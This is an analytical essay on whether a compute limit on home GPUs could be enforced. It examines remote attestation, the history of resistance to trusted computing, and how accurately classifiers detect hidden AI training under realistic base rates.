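A workload report or a location check is useless if the owner of the computer can forge it, and the owner of an ordinary computer can make its software report anything. Remote attestation is meant to prevent such forgery. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip, where the owner can neither read nor change it. The chip uses the key to sign a record of the software that the computer loaded, and an outsider compares the record with a list of acceptable software.

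Attestation already has commercial uses. A bank can refuse transactions with a computer whose software it does not recognise, and a manufacturer can withhold a private AI model from a device until the device passes a check. Enforcing a compute limit would be harder, because a regulator needs to know how much training a computer has done, while attestation shows only which programs it loaded.

### Recording the software as it loads

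The record consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

In a personal computer, the secret key usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that may be a separate chip or part of the main one. The TPM also contains registers that record how the computer started. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only submit a measurement, meaning the hash of some piece of software, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

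new = H(old, measurement)

When the computer turns on, the register starts at a fixed value such as zero. A small piece of built-in code hashes the main firmware, submits the result to the register and then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, which does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The register then holds H(H(H(0, firmware), bootloader), kernel), where H is the hash function and each name stands for the hash of that software. This process is called measured boot, and the kernel can continue it by measuring drivers and applications.

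Suppose someone installs a tampered kernel. The bootloader records the kernel's hash in the register before starting it, so the tampered code runs too late to prevent the recording. To hide the evidence, the code would have to find a measurement that returned the register to the approved value, which would take around 2^256 guesses. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the bootloader then measures the same kernel again.

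Measured boot alone lets any software run, but a separate feature, secure boot, refuses software without an accepted signature. Many computer makers preload certificates for secure boot from the main operating-system vendors, such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

### The challenge and the reply

The usual names for the participants come from RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device an Attester and its report Evidence. A Verifier checks the Evidence, and a Relying Party decides what to do about the result. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider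 supplies the hashes of known software.

With a TPM, a check works like this:

1. The Verifier sends the computer a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. The computer sends back the signed report and a log of the individual measurements.
3. The Verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to a manufacturer that it trusts, and confirms that nobody has revoked them.
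4. The Verifier repeats the register calculation using the log. If the owner has removed or altered an entry, the answer will not match the signed value.
5. The Verifier compares the measurements with the approved values and sends its result to the Relying Party.

The nonce stops the owner from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the software.

Data centres use the same roles for a different purpose. A customer who rents a computer wants to know that the company operating it cannot read or alter the customer's data. Under a compute limit, the government would be checking on the computer's owner.

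| Role | Rented data-centre computer | Home computer under a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The rented machine and its GPU | The owner's machine and its GPU |
| Verifier | The customer's software or a verification service | A regulator or its contractor |
| Relying Party | The customer, before sending private data | The authority that permits use of the GPU or investigates the owner |
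| Endorser | The chip manufacturers | The chip manufacturers |
| Reference Value Provider | The suppliers of the firmware and the system | The supplier of every approved program that the check covers |
| Verifier Owner, who sets the Verifier's rules | Usually the customer | The government |

The security problem is harder on a home computer because the owner has it within reach for years. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession makes several attacks possible. Nvidia's data-centre design does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

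### What the report does not show

If the hardware and keys are secure, a valid report proves that the computer loaded particular software. But a computer that has been on for a month can put a new signature on month-old measurements, and an attacker may have exploited a flaw in the approved software since those measurements were taken.

The report also doesn't show what the software computed. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, is the same program whether someone uses it to train a tiny model or a prohibited one. Users usually control a framework with a script they write themselves, and hashing the framework doesn't identify that script. If the operating system hashed scripts too, the approved list would have to include every script a programmer might write.

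A report from one computer also cannot show that its owner has no others. The owner could forward the Verifier's challenge from a prohibited machine to an approved one and return the approved machine's reply. To prevent this, the Verifier needs a way to tie the reply to the machine it meant to check, such as a register of every device's key.

A regulator who wanted to enforce a compute limit through software would need to control several layers. An approved framework would have to count the operations used in training and stop at the limit. The operating system would have to prevent other programs from doing the same arithmetic on the GPU. The driver, which passes work to the GPU, would also have to be trustworthy. Games and video editors send their own programs to the GPU, and web pages can do so through a browser. The regulator would have to approve all these applications or find a driver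 that could reliably count their work.

### A student with a self-compiled Linux system

Suppose such a scheme is in force and gaming cards support attestation. A student with an RTX 5090 wants to train a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP in total. The card could do this in about four hours at 40 percent of its full speed. The draft treaty would require a report at 10^22 FLOP, more than 8,000 times as much.

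The student uses Linux, whose source code anyone may change, and has altered a kernel setting for an old keyboard and compiled the kernel. The Verifier receives a fresh report with a valid signature from a genuine TPM. The firmware, bootloader and GPU firmware are on the approved list, but the kernel's hash is not, so the computer fails the check.

The Verifier cannot distinguish the student's keyboard change from one that hides illegal training, because a hash does not reveal what a program does. Even a kernel compiled from unchanged source code might differ from the approved one, since compiled kernels normally include details such as the time of compilation. A neighbour with an approved system could pass the check and then train a prohibited model, unless some part of that system measured the computation and stopped the training.

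Checking only the GPU would let the student pass, but it would also let cheats through. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer says the GPU still passed verification after they loaded a modified Nvidia kernel module. A reply explains that Nvidia's check covers the firmware on the GPU but not the kernel driver. Someone could therefore alter the driver to under-report training without affecting the GPU's report. To catch this, the Verifier would need a separate report on the rest of the computer.

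If the regulator exempted self-compiled kernels, anyone who wanted to train a prohibited model could compile one. Letting the student register the new hash would have almost the same effect unless an inspector reviewed the source code and confirmed that it produced that kernel. The student would then need another review after the next change. Exempting small training runs on unapproved systems wouldn't help either, because the regulator would have only the student's word for their size.

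A narrower exemption would let the student run any kernel inside an approved hypervisor, a program that hosts other operating systems. The hypervisor would control the GPU and count the work the student's system sent to the GPU. The student could keep the keyboard fix, but would no longer have full control of the computer.

### A meter inside the GPU

If the GPU itself kept a trustworthy count of its operations, the kernel would matter much less. The GPU could sign its total along with the Verifier's nonce, and the student's computer would report about 1.2 × 10^18 operations for the training run under any operating system. The counter would have to keep its total through restarts, and it would need a standard way to count arithmetic at different precisions. It would also count games and graphics, and someone who divided a large run among several cards would have a modest total on each.

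No such meter exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 already has counters for FLOP and memory traffic. These would be the cheapest starting point, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three proposed designs against someone determined to cheat. The counters are also unavailable when a regulator would find them most useful. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia turns off performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing.

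Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would then take four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, at the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, a single gaming card could match a 10^24 FLOP training run. The estimate is for AI chips, and households might take longer than data centres to replace theirs.

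### Recognising the device

A permanent key is useful for security but bad for privacy. If a computer signed every report with the same key, any two organisations that received its reports could match them and track the computer from one service to another. An intermediary can reduce this problem by checking the permanent key and certifying a different key for each purpose, but the intermediary could still link all those keys to the same computer.

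Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes the need to trust an intermediary in this way. An issuer checks the device once and gives it a credential. For each later report, the device proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The Verifier learns that the report came from some genuine device in a large group. A draft listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* fits the method into the RFC 9334 architecture by adding a role called the DAA Issuer.

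The method can also give a device a stable pseudonym for one Verifier and a different one for each other Verifier. A regulator could then add up a device's compute over several months and notice if one machine was answering for two. Enforcement would still be difficult. If a million registered devices are due to report and only 999,998 pseudonyms appear, the regulator knows that two devices are missing but not whose they are.

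Anonymous signatures do not hide the rest of the report. The student's kernel may be the only one with its hash, which would make the student recognisable every time. Privacy protection would be weakest for people who had changed their software, because those with standard systems would be much harder to single out.

Nvidia's current system does not hide which GPU is being checked. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unique key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU during manufacture. A chain of five certificates links Nvidia's root certificate to the key that signs the GPU's reports. Each report has 64 measurement records, which the Verifier compares with reference files from Nvidia. The Verifier also uses an Nvidia service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. If every home computer went through this process, Nvidia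 could learn which GPUs the regulator was checking and when. A sample result published by Intel (2026) includes each GPU's unique identifier and driver version.

### Which GPUs support attestation?

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists four GPU models for confidential computing, the set of features that includes attestation: the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin generation, with protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's was the only GPU system of this kind entering large-scale use in September 2025.

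No GeForce gaming card is on the list. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also states that Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre parts and does not cover consumer Blackwell cards such as the RTX 5090. Even the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI developers, lacks confidential computing, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

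The gap between gaming and server hardware may be smaller than the list suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* reports that the RTX Pro 6000 uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Nvidia could perhaps add attestation to future gaming cards without designing a completely new chip. It is less clear whether cards already in people's homes have the keys and circuits that attestation requires.

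The rest of the computer would also have to change. Nvidia's system requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which those companies provide mainly for servers. The processor and the GPU produce separate reports, and a Verifier needs both. Intel warns that checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution. Many personal computers have a TPM and could report how they started, but that report would not cover the firmware on a gaming card.

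### Who would control the keys and the list?

A compute limit based on attestation would give a lot of power to whoever held the root keys. Someone with a manufacturer's root key could certify a fake device that existed only as software, which could then send perfect reports whatever the computer was doing. The holder could also revoke a real device's certificates, making it fail its next check. Manufacturers are the natural holders because they install the device keys at the factory, but a home computer may contain security chips from several companies, and the Verifier would have to trust all of them.

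This would be awkward for a treaty between the United States and China. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so Chinese officials might worry that the American government could obtain false certificates for its own machines. American officials would have the same worry about chips from Chinese manufacturers.

Whoever maintains the approved list decides which operating systems people may use. Linux developers often release fixes, and each new kernel has a new hash. If approval took two weeks, an owner would have to choose between fixing a security flaw promptly and passing the check. The regulator could let software companies approve their own products, but it would then rely on them to enforce the limit. It would also have to decide who could approve kernels built by a volunteer project or by a student at home.

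Dividing control among several parties would reduce the danger of abuse. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a security processor for AI chips that accepts new firmware only when a set number of authorised parties have signed it. They would publish the design and code for outside inspection, and suggest letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules if later ones became too restrictive. A similar arrangement could govern a list of approved software. Dividing control would not settle who first installs the keys, so Petrie and colleagues also propose monitoring the supply chain.

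Even an honest authority would have to keep its service running. Intel's combined check sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and if Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. Intel can run that part itself, but it still needs Nvidia's reference files and certificate records. A data centre can retry a few minutes later, but if home GPUs needed a recent result to work, a long outage could disable millions of them. A grace period would keep them running, but it would also give people time to train models without being checked.

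## Why was trusted computing on personal computers resisted?

Trusted computing means hardware and software that outsiders can rely on even against the owner's wishes. People objected to it long before anyone proposed a compute limit. The first large dispute began in 1999, over a serial number that Intel put in its Pentium III processors.

### Intel's serial number

Each Pentium III had a unique number, which Intel said would make online shopping safer. Users could turn the feature off, but it would come back on whenever the computer restarted. On 25 January 1999, three privacy groups announced a boycott, and Intel said the same day that the feature would stay off unless users turned it on, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). In February, privacy groups accused Intel of misleading the public about the change, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999).

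In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) argued that the ID number would not work, because a website had to ask software on the visitor's computer for it, and that software could send back a false one. He said criminals would fake their numbers while everyone else lost privacy. He also found it hard to believe that computers were dangerous enough to track individually, like handguns and cars. People who now want a register of AI chips think some hardware is that dangerous.

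Intel left the processor serial number out of its next processor, Willamette. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, attributed this to fear of another privacy campaign. Intel denied this, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity", according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The boycott may therefore have helped end a feature that already had few users.

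Intel pointed instead to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that was designing security hardware for PCs. In *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the security researcher Anderson (2003) thought that the serial number was an early step in the same programme and that the backlash had led Intel to work with other companies rather than act alone. The alliance's chip became the TPM, whose signed reports dealt with Schneier's technical objection but made the question of control more serious.

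### Palladium and its critics

In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, Palladium. A PC would have a protected area alongside Windows, where programs could keep secrets from the rest of the machine and prove their identity to outsiders. John Manferdelli, who ran the project, said in an interview published by Microsoft (2002) that it had grown out of work on protecting online films. The team then saw wider uses, such as protecting people from spyware and identity theft, and improving security for banks, hospitals and governments. Microsoft renamed the plan the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003.

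Trusted computing's origins in film protection hurt its reputation, because film studios want to protect their films from the computer's owner. Schneier liked much of the design but feared a future in which "our computers are no longer our computers" (comment reprinted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium*, 2003).

Anderson's main argument was that trusted computing would give software suppliers more economic power over their customers. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to change its word processor could install the new program, retrain its staff and convert its files. With trusted computing, if a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would first need signed permission from each of them. Few firms would bother, so the existing supplier could raise its prices.

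Censors could use the same controls. Anderson expected a court order against an indecent picture of a child to come first, then libel and copyright claims, and eventually orders against political writing. He also imagined an American president with a button that turned off every PC in China. He conceded that this was a slight exaggeration, but the prospect would give Chinese officials another reason to distrust keys held in America.

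Supporters replied that owners could turn the system off, but Anderson answered that owners who did so would lose the keys to their files and bank accounts. He thought turning it off might be intolerable by 2008. That date was much too early for PCs, but banking apps on phones later came to work roughly this way.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman, who leads the free software movement, asked whose orders a computer should follow and renamed trusted computing "treacherous computing". He was particularly worried that programs would keep downloading new rules, so the terms could change after people had come to depend on them. For example, an employee told by email to shred audit documents could not show the message to a reporter, because the reporter's computer would refuse to open it. Stallman doubted that individual refusals would be enough, because people would accept restricted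 machines one by one just to read each other's files. He therefore called for organised opposition.

Schoen (2003) made the most precise criticism in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He accepted that the new hardware had real security benefits and rejected the rumour that it would stop people running other software. He objected to remote attestation, which would let websites verify which browser a visitor was using. Without it, websites could not be sure, so they could not force anyone to use a particular browser. When Microsoft's MSN service briefly turned away rival browsers, users got in by making their browsers impersonate Microsoft's, which attestation would have exposed.

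### What the defenders promised

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, replied to an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ. He complained that critics had confused the TCPA chip with Palladium and presented speculation as fact. The specification had no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers. The chip only responded to requests, so it could not control what a computer ran. It stored private keys where no virus could steal them, and it could keep data locked if someone had tampered with the operating system. Safford disliked copy protection too, but thought condemning the chip for it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

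Microsoft was less consistent about whether Palladium would protect against viruses. Manferdelli had said it would "greatly reduce the risk of many viruses". A year later, Microsoft (2003) blamed the media for hype and said in an FAQ that the system would not stop viruses by itself, since Windows and any viruses in it would run as before. But it said the system could help antivirus programs guarantee that they had not been corrupted.

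Both defenders stressed that the owner would stay in control. A compulsory compute limit would have to break most of the assurances they gave.

| Assurance in 2002 and 2003 | What a compulsory compute limit would need |
|---|---|
| The owner can switch the chip off | A penalty for doing so, or a GPU that then stops training models |
| The owner decides who may use the chip's identifying key | Reports whether or not the owner agrees |
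| The chip is not built to resist physical attack by its owner | Hardware that withstands an owner with years of access |
| Using the chip requires no central authority | A regulator that decides which keys to accept |
| Microsoft opposes "policing functions" in PCs | Policing, which is the purpose of the scheme |

Safford's description of the chip was largely right, but the critics were describing what companies and governments might build around it. His comparison with encryption works only as long as owners choose what the chip protects.

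Public opposition helped stop Palladium, but it was perhaps not the main cause. In May 2004 a Microsoft manager, Mario Juarez, said the company was shelving the project because customers and software developers did not want to rewrite their programs, according to CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*. The next day Juarez insisted that the project was "alive and kicking", eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) reported. Support for the TPM and a secure start-up feature survived in the next version of Windows, according to IT World Canada.

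### Why an owner override would defeat a compute limit

Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override. An owner who was physically present could tell the computer to sign a report that did not match the software it was running. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect tampering that a customer did not know about, but it could not penalise customers for changes they had made themselves.

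Suppose someone wants to train a prohibited model on their home computer and installs a driver that hides the training. The TPM records the altered software, but the owner orders it to sign the measurements of an approved system instead. The signed report passes every check and looks the same to the regulator as one from a law-abiding household.

Making the override harder to use would not help much, because the people a compute limit is meant to stop have the strongest reason to use it. Schoen openly accepted that Owner Override would also make it impossible to use attestation against cheats in online games, or to trust calculations done by strangers who volunteer their computers. He thought the gains in competition and personal control outweighed these drawbacks. Someone who believes that an illegal training run could kill everyone would weigh them very differently.

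The override belongs to whoever owns the machine, so a company could still check its employees' computers. Barnett's suggestion that small buyers rent computing time would be compatible with the override, because the cloud company would own the hardware and could report honestly on its customers' use.

One compromise for home computers would be to let owners disguise everything except a count of the GPU's operations. Websites could not then require a particular browser, and the student who compiled their own kernel would not have to explain it. This would meet most of Schoen's concerns about competition, but not his principle that the owner's wishes should always prevail. It would also require a trustworthy meter, which no GPU yet has.

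### What people accepted later

Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM. Microsoft justified the rule as protection against ransomware and state-sponsored attacks, and noted that companies could use the chip to check the health of their devices. Critics at secret club (2021) replied that the chip helped "to protect the PC against you, its owner". Microsoft has kept the requirement, and Hosking (2024) called the chip a necessity in *TPM 2.0*, a post on a Microsoft blog. However, the rule does not cover every version of Windows, according to heise online's *Microsoft sticks to system requirements for Windows 11*.

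People with older computers had some choice. They could buy another year of Windows 10 security updates for $30, according to Neowin's *Microsoft*. ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* explains that they could also install Windows 11 without a TPM by a method Microsoft provided, though the company would not guarantee future updates. Windows 11 can evidently run without proving anything to Microsoft, so the spread of TPMs is weak evidence that people would accept compulsory reporting.

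Some former sceptics have come to accept the chip. Stallman wrote in 2015 that TPMs had failed for remote attestation and were not dangerous, but in 2022 he wrote that the newer version had made the threat real. McDowell (2025), in *Don't fear the TPM*, told a conference of Debian Linux developers that the chips were becoming popular with Linux users, who had avoided them for years. Those users want the chips for their own security, a use that Schoen and Anderson would have had little reason to oppose.

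Restrictions on owners met less opposition in graphics hardware. Garrett (2025), in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, points out that campaigners watched the TPM while manufacturers quietly built copy protection into graphics hardware. A streaming service can send a film that the GPU decrypts in memory the operating system cannot read, which is why a screenshot of the film may show only a black window. Companies can therefore already use consumer graphics hardware to hide data from its owner. Using it to count and report the owner's calculations would go further, but would not be an entirely new kind of restriction.

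Trusted computing has gone further on phones than on PCs. Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check that a phone runs an official version of Android. Stallman complains that this stops some banking apps from working on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. The situation closely resembles the example Schoen gave in 2003 of a website that refuses visitors who cannot prove they are using approved software.

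Online games use similar checks against cheats. *Battlefield 6*, released in 2025, will not run on a PC unless secure boot is on. The shooter *Valorant* uses TPM attestation to some extent, according to *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (excors, 2025). Attestation can expose cheats that imitate a TPM and send innocent-looking replies. But the commenter adds that a banned player can install a separate TPM chip and replace it after each ban. If that is right, a regulator who identified home computers by their TPMs could lose track of them just as easily.

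### A condition of one service or of the whole computer

In 2023 Google engineers proposed extending such checks to the web. To combat bots and fraud, Web Environment Integrity would have let a website request a signed statement that a visitor's browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. Mozilla and other browser makers objected that it would let websites shut out unusual browsers and operating systems. The engineers had considered making a small share of browsers withhold the statement at random, so that no website could require it. That safeguard would be useless for a compute limit, since offenders could hide among the exempt computers. Google dropped the plan that November, citing the feedback, and turned to a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

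People have tolerated attestation more readily when only one service required it. A player who dislikes a game's anti-cheat checks can play something else. Intel's serial number applied to the whole computer, and Web Environment Integrity could have spread to any website, so both were harder to avoid by giving up one product. This pattern is rough, and people who tolerated a check did not necessarily agree to it. Few customers were ever asked about copy protection in their GPUs, and someone whose bank requires an approved phone may have no convenient alternative.

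A compute limit would not give owners access to a film, game or bank account in return for reporting. A government could try to add a benefit, for example by giving GPU driver updates only to computers that report. Most people would probably accept this, but someone planning an illegal training run could do without the updates, so a voluntary scheme would mainly collect reports from people who comply with the limit.

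Google's latest change to Android moves towards a general condition on installing apps. In August 2025 the company announced that certified Android devices would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity with Google, even if the apps came from outside its store. Enforcement was due to begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. After protests, Google said it would let experienced users install unverified apps if they accepted the risk. Google can allow this exception because the rule is meant to protect owners from scams. A compute limit is meant to protect other people from the owner, so the same exception would let owners bypass the limit when it was supposed to stop them.

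## Can a monitor tell AI training from other heavy computing?

Remote attestation can show which programs a computer loaded, but not whether anyone used them to train a model. Workload classification software infers what kind of calculation a chip is doing from signals such as its power draw and memory use, without reading the program or its data. In tests published in 2026, classifiers recognised training with 97 or 98 percent accuracy. That may be accurate enough for a few hundred data centres, where inspectors can follow up each alarm, but it is far too inaccurate for 100 million home computers, nearly all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

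### The physical signs of training

Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A forward pass, which turns an input into a prediction, takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Inference needs only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second calculation lets it continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as a forward pass.

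*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives training's extra energy use as the main reason for optimism about detection. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, and nobody can remove the difference without giving up the parameter updates. But a power meter does not count tokens, and a busy GPU can draw close to its maximum power during either activity. Training a model on some text uses about as much energy as running the finished model on three times as much text.

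The pattern of the work over time reveals more. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The current was fairly steady during the forward and backward passes of training, but dipped during the optimizer update, when the software changes the model's parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models they had left out of its training data.

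Memory use and clock speeds also help identify training. Memory use often climbs at the start of a training run, then levels off once the software has set aside space for the gradients and other training data. Clock speeds show how fast the chip is working. When several GPUs train a model together, they also exchange results in regular bursts, which are one of the clearest signs of training. This sign is missing in most homes because a single gaming card has no other GPU to exchange results with.

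A simple cut-off on these signals would not be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups that involved no training and measured how much arithmetic a GPU did for each byte it moved from memory. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the ratio was within the range typical of training. These included image-recognition models and language models reading a prompt. The researchers concluded that a classifier has to look at how the signals change over time.

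### Rahman and Tajdari's tests

The monitor used nine counters that Nvidia's management software already provides: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second did not measurably slow the GPU.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, including a laptop chip and two gaming cards. In 867 of the runs they trained a model, and in 421 of those they disguised the training as something else. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs.

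The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window. They tested the classifier on runs kept out of its training data.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Windows of all kinds that it classified correctly |
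| Recall | 98.9% | Training windows that it recognised |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Other windows that it wrongly flagged as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Flags that were correct |

Disguised training was harder to recognise if the classifier's training data contained no examples of that disguise. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases, in which the person hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the researchers added examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. Even without examples, it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. Rahman and Tajdari call hidden training on a single GPU much less important, which is reasonable for data centres, but it would be the main concern for a limit on personal computers.

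Classifiers trained on one GPU model often did badly on another. Those trained on a consumer GPU were often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre GPUs. However, a classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models tested was more than 99 percent accurate on the ninth for undisguised work, so a regulator could avoid most of this problem by collecting data from many models. All nine came from Nvidia, so the tests don't show how well the method works on other companies' chips.

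A bigger problem for home monitoring is the variety of software people use. Home computers would regularly run work missing from the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained the classifier without one whole kind of undisguised work and then tested it on that kind, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. The named test workloads include no video games, which are what people buy gaming cards for, so the false-positive rate in homes could be well above or below 3.06 percent.

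All these results also assume that the GPU's owner cannot alter the counters or send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed reports and protection for the monitoring software. They checked the power counter against a smart plug on a desktop with an RTX 5080. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported matched about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The counter is accurate when nobody interferes with it, but the experiment does not show that it would stay accurate if the owner tried to deceive a regulator.

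### Measurements that need less trust

Gargiulo and Kulp use a probe held by the inspector instead of the GPU's own counters. They acknowledge that this requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. For a home computer, someone would have to open the case, fit the probe and make sure it stayed there.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor a GPU's activity without trusting the GPU or the computer it was in. They sent the GPU puzzles and timed its answers, since a GPU busy with other work takes longer to reply. One puzzle took an average of 19 seconds on an otherwise idle data-centre GPU, 33 seconds when the GPU was also running a small language model, and 52 seconds with a larger one.

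Running puzzles continuously used extra power and slowed the models down. Another test filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and checked at unpredictable times that the data was still there. This used little power but took up most of the memory. Both tests can show that a GPU is busy or short of memory, but a demanding game could have the same effect. Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside inference rather than training, and reported no false-positive or false-negative rates.

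More detailed measurements are possible, but they greatly slow the job being measured. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a profiler, a tool programmers normally use to find out why their code is slow. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists tests on two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, as well as the H100. The method checks whether a running model is larger or smaller than its operator claims, and was not a test for training. A profiler this slow could be used on a home computer only for occasional checks.

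Another approach is to have owners declare what they plan to run and look for anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it was idle or running a small language model, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among the declared inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

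A detector that flags all undeclared work could suit a data centre that does a few kinds of work all day, but on a home computer it would flag every new game. In simulations of undeclared but ordinary non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, as intended. Even if owners declared everything, one false alarm per 8.8 hours of use would add up to about 34 million a day across 100 million machines used for three hours each. That estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate is based on a single alarm.

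### Finding 1,000 violators among 100 million GPUs

Suppose that 100 million home GPUs report to a regulator and that 1,000 of them are training prohibited models. The regulator checks one 30-second window from each GPU, and the classifier performs as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. The classifier flags 989 of the 1,000 violators. It also flags 3.06 percent of the 99,999,000 others, or about 3.06 million, so only about one flag in 3,100 is correct. At one working day per flag, checking them all would take 14,000 inspectors about a year.

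The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of machines that are breaking the rule, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. In the tests, 62 percent of the runs were training, so a flag was very likely to be right. In the example, p is only one in 100,000. A flag is still strong evidence, raising the odds that a machine is breaking the rule about 32-fold, but those odds start so low that the owner of a flagged machine is almost certainly innocent.

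The regulator could require a higher score before flagging a machine, but it would then miss more violators. For there to be only one false flag for each real violator, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, which is 3,000 times lower than in the tests. To show that a classifier was that good, researchers would need, as a rule of thumb, about 300,000 independent innocent cases without a single false flag, and Rahman and Tajdari had only 537 runs that were not training.

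Checking each machine again would help if the errors were independent, so that one mistake about a machine didn't make another more likely. If a machine must be flagged in all k independent checks, r and f in the formula become r^k and f^k. The table compares this with a case in which the classifier misclassifies 0.3 percent of innocent machines every time because of something their owners regularly run. Both cases start with the same overall false-positive rate.

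| Flags in a row | Violators flagged every time | Innocent machines, independent errors | Innocent machines, some errors permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 3,060,000 | 3,060,000 |
| 2 | 978 | 94,000 | 376,000 |
| 3 | 967 | 2,900 | 302,000 |
| 4 | 957 | 88 | 300,000 |

Four checks almost solve the problem if their errors are independent. But if every check wrongly flags the same people, the regulator still has about 300 innocent suspects for every violator, no matter how many more checks it runs. Checks on violators would not be independent either, since someone whose disguise worked once could keep using it. The first check would miss more than half of the violators who used the hardest disguises, on which accuracy fell to 43 percent.

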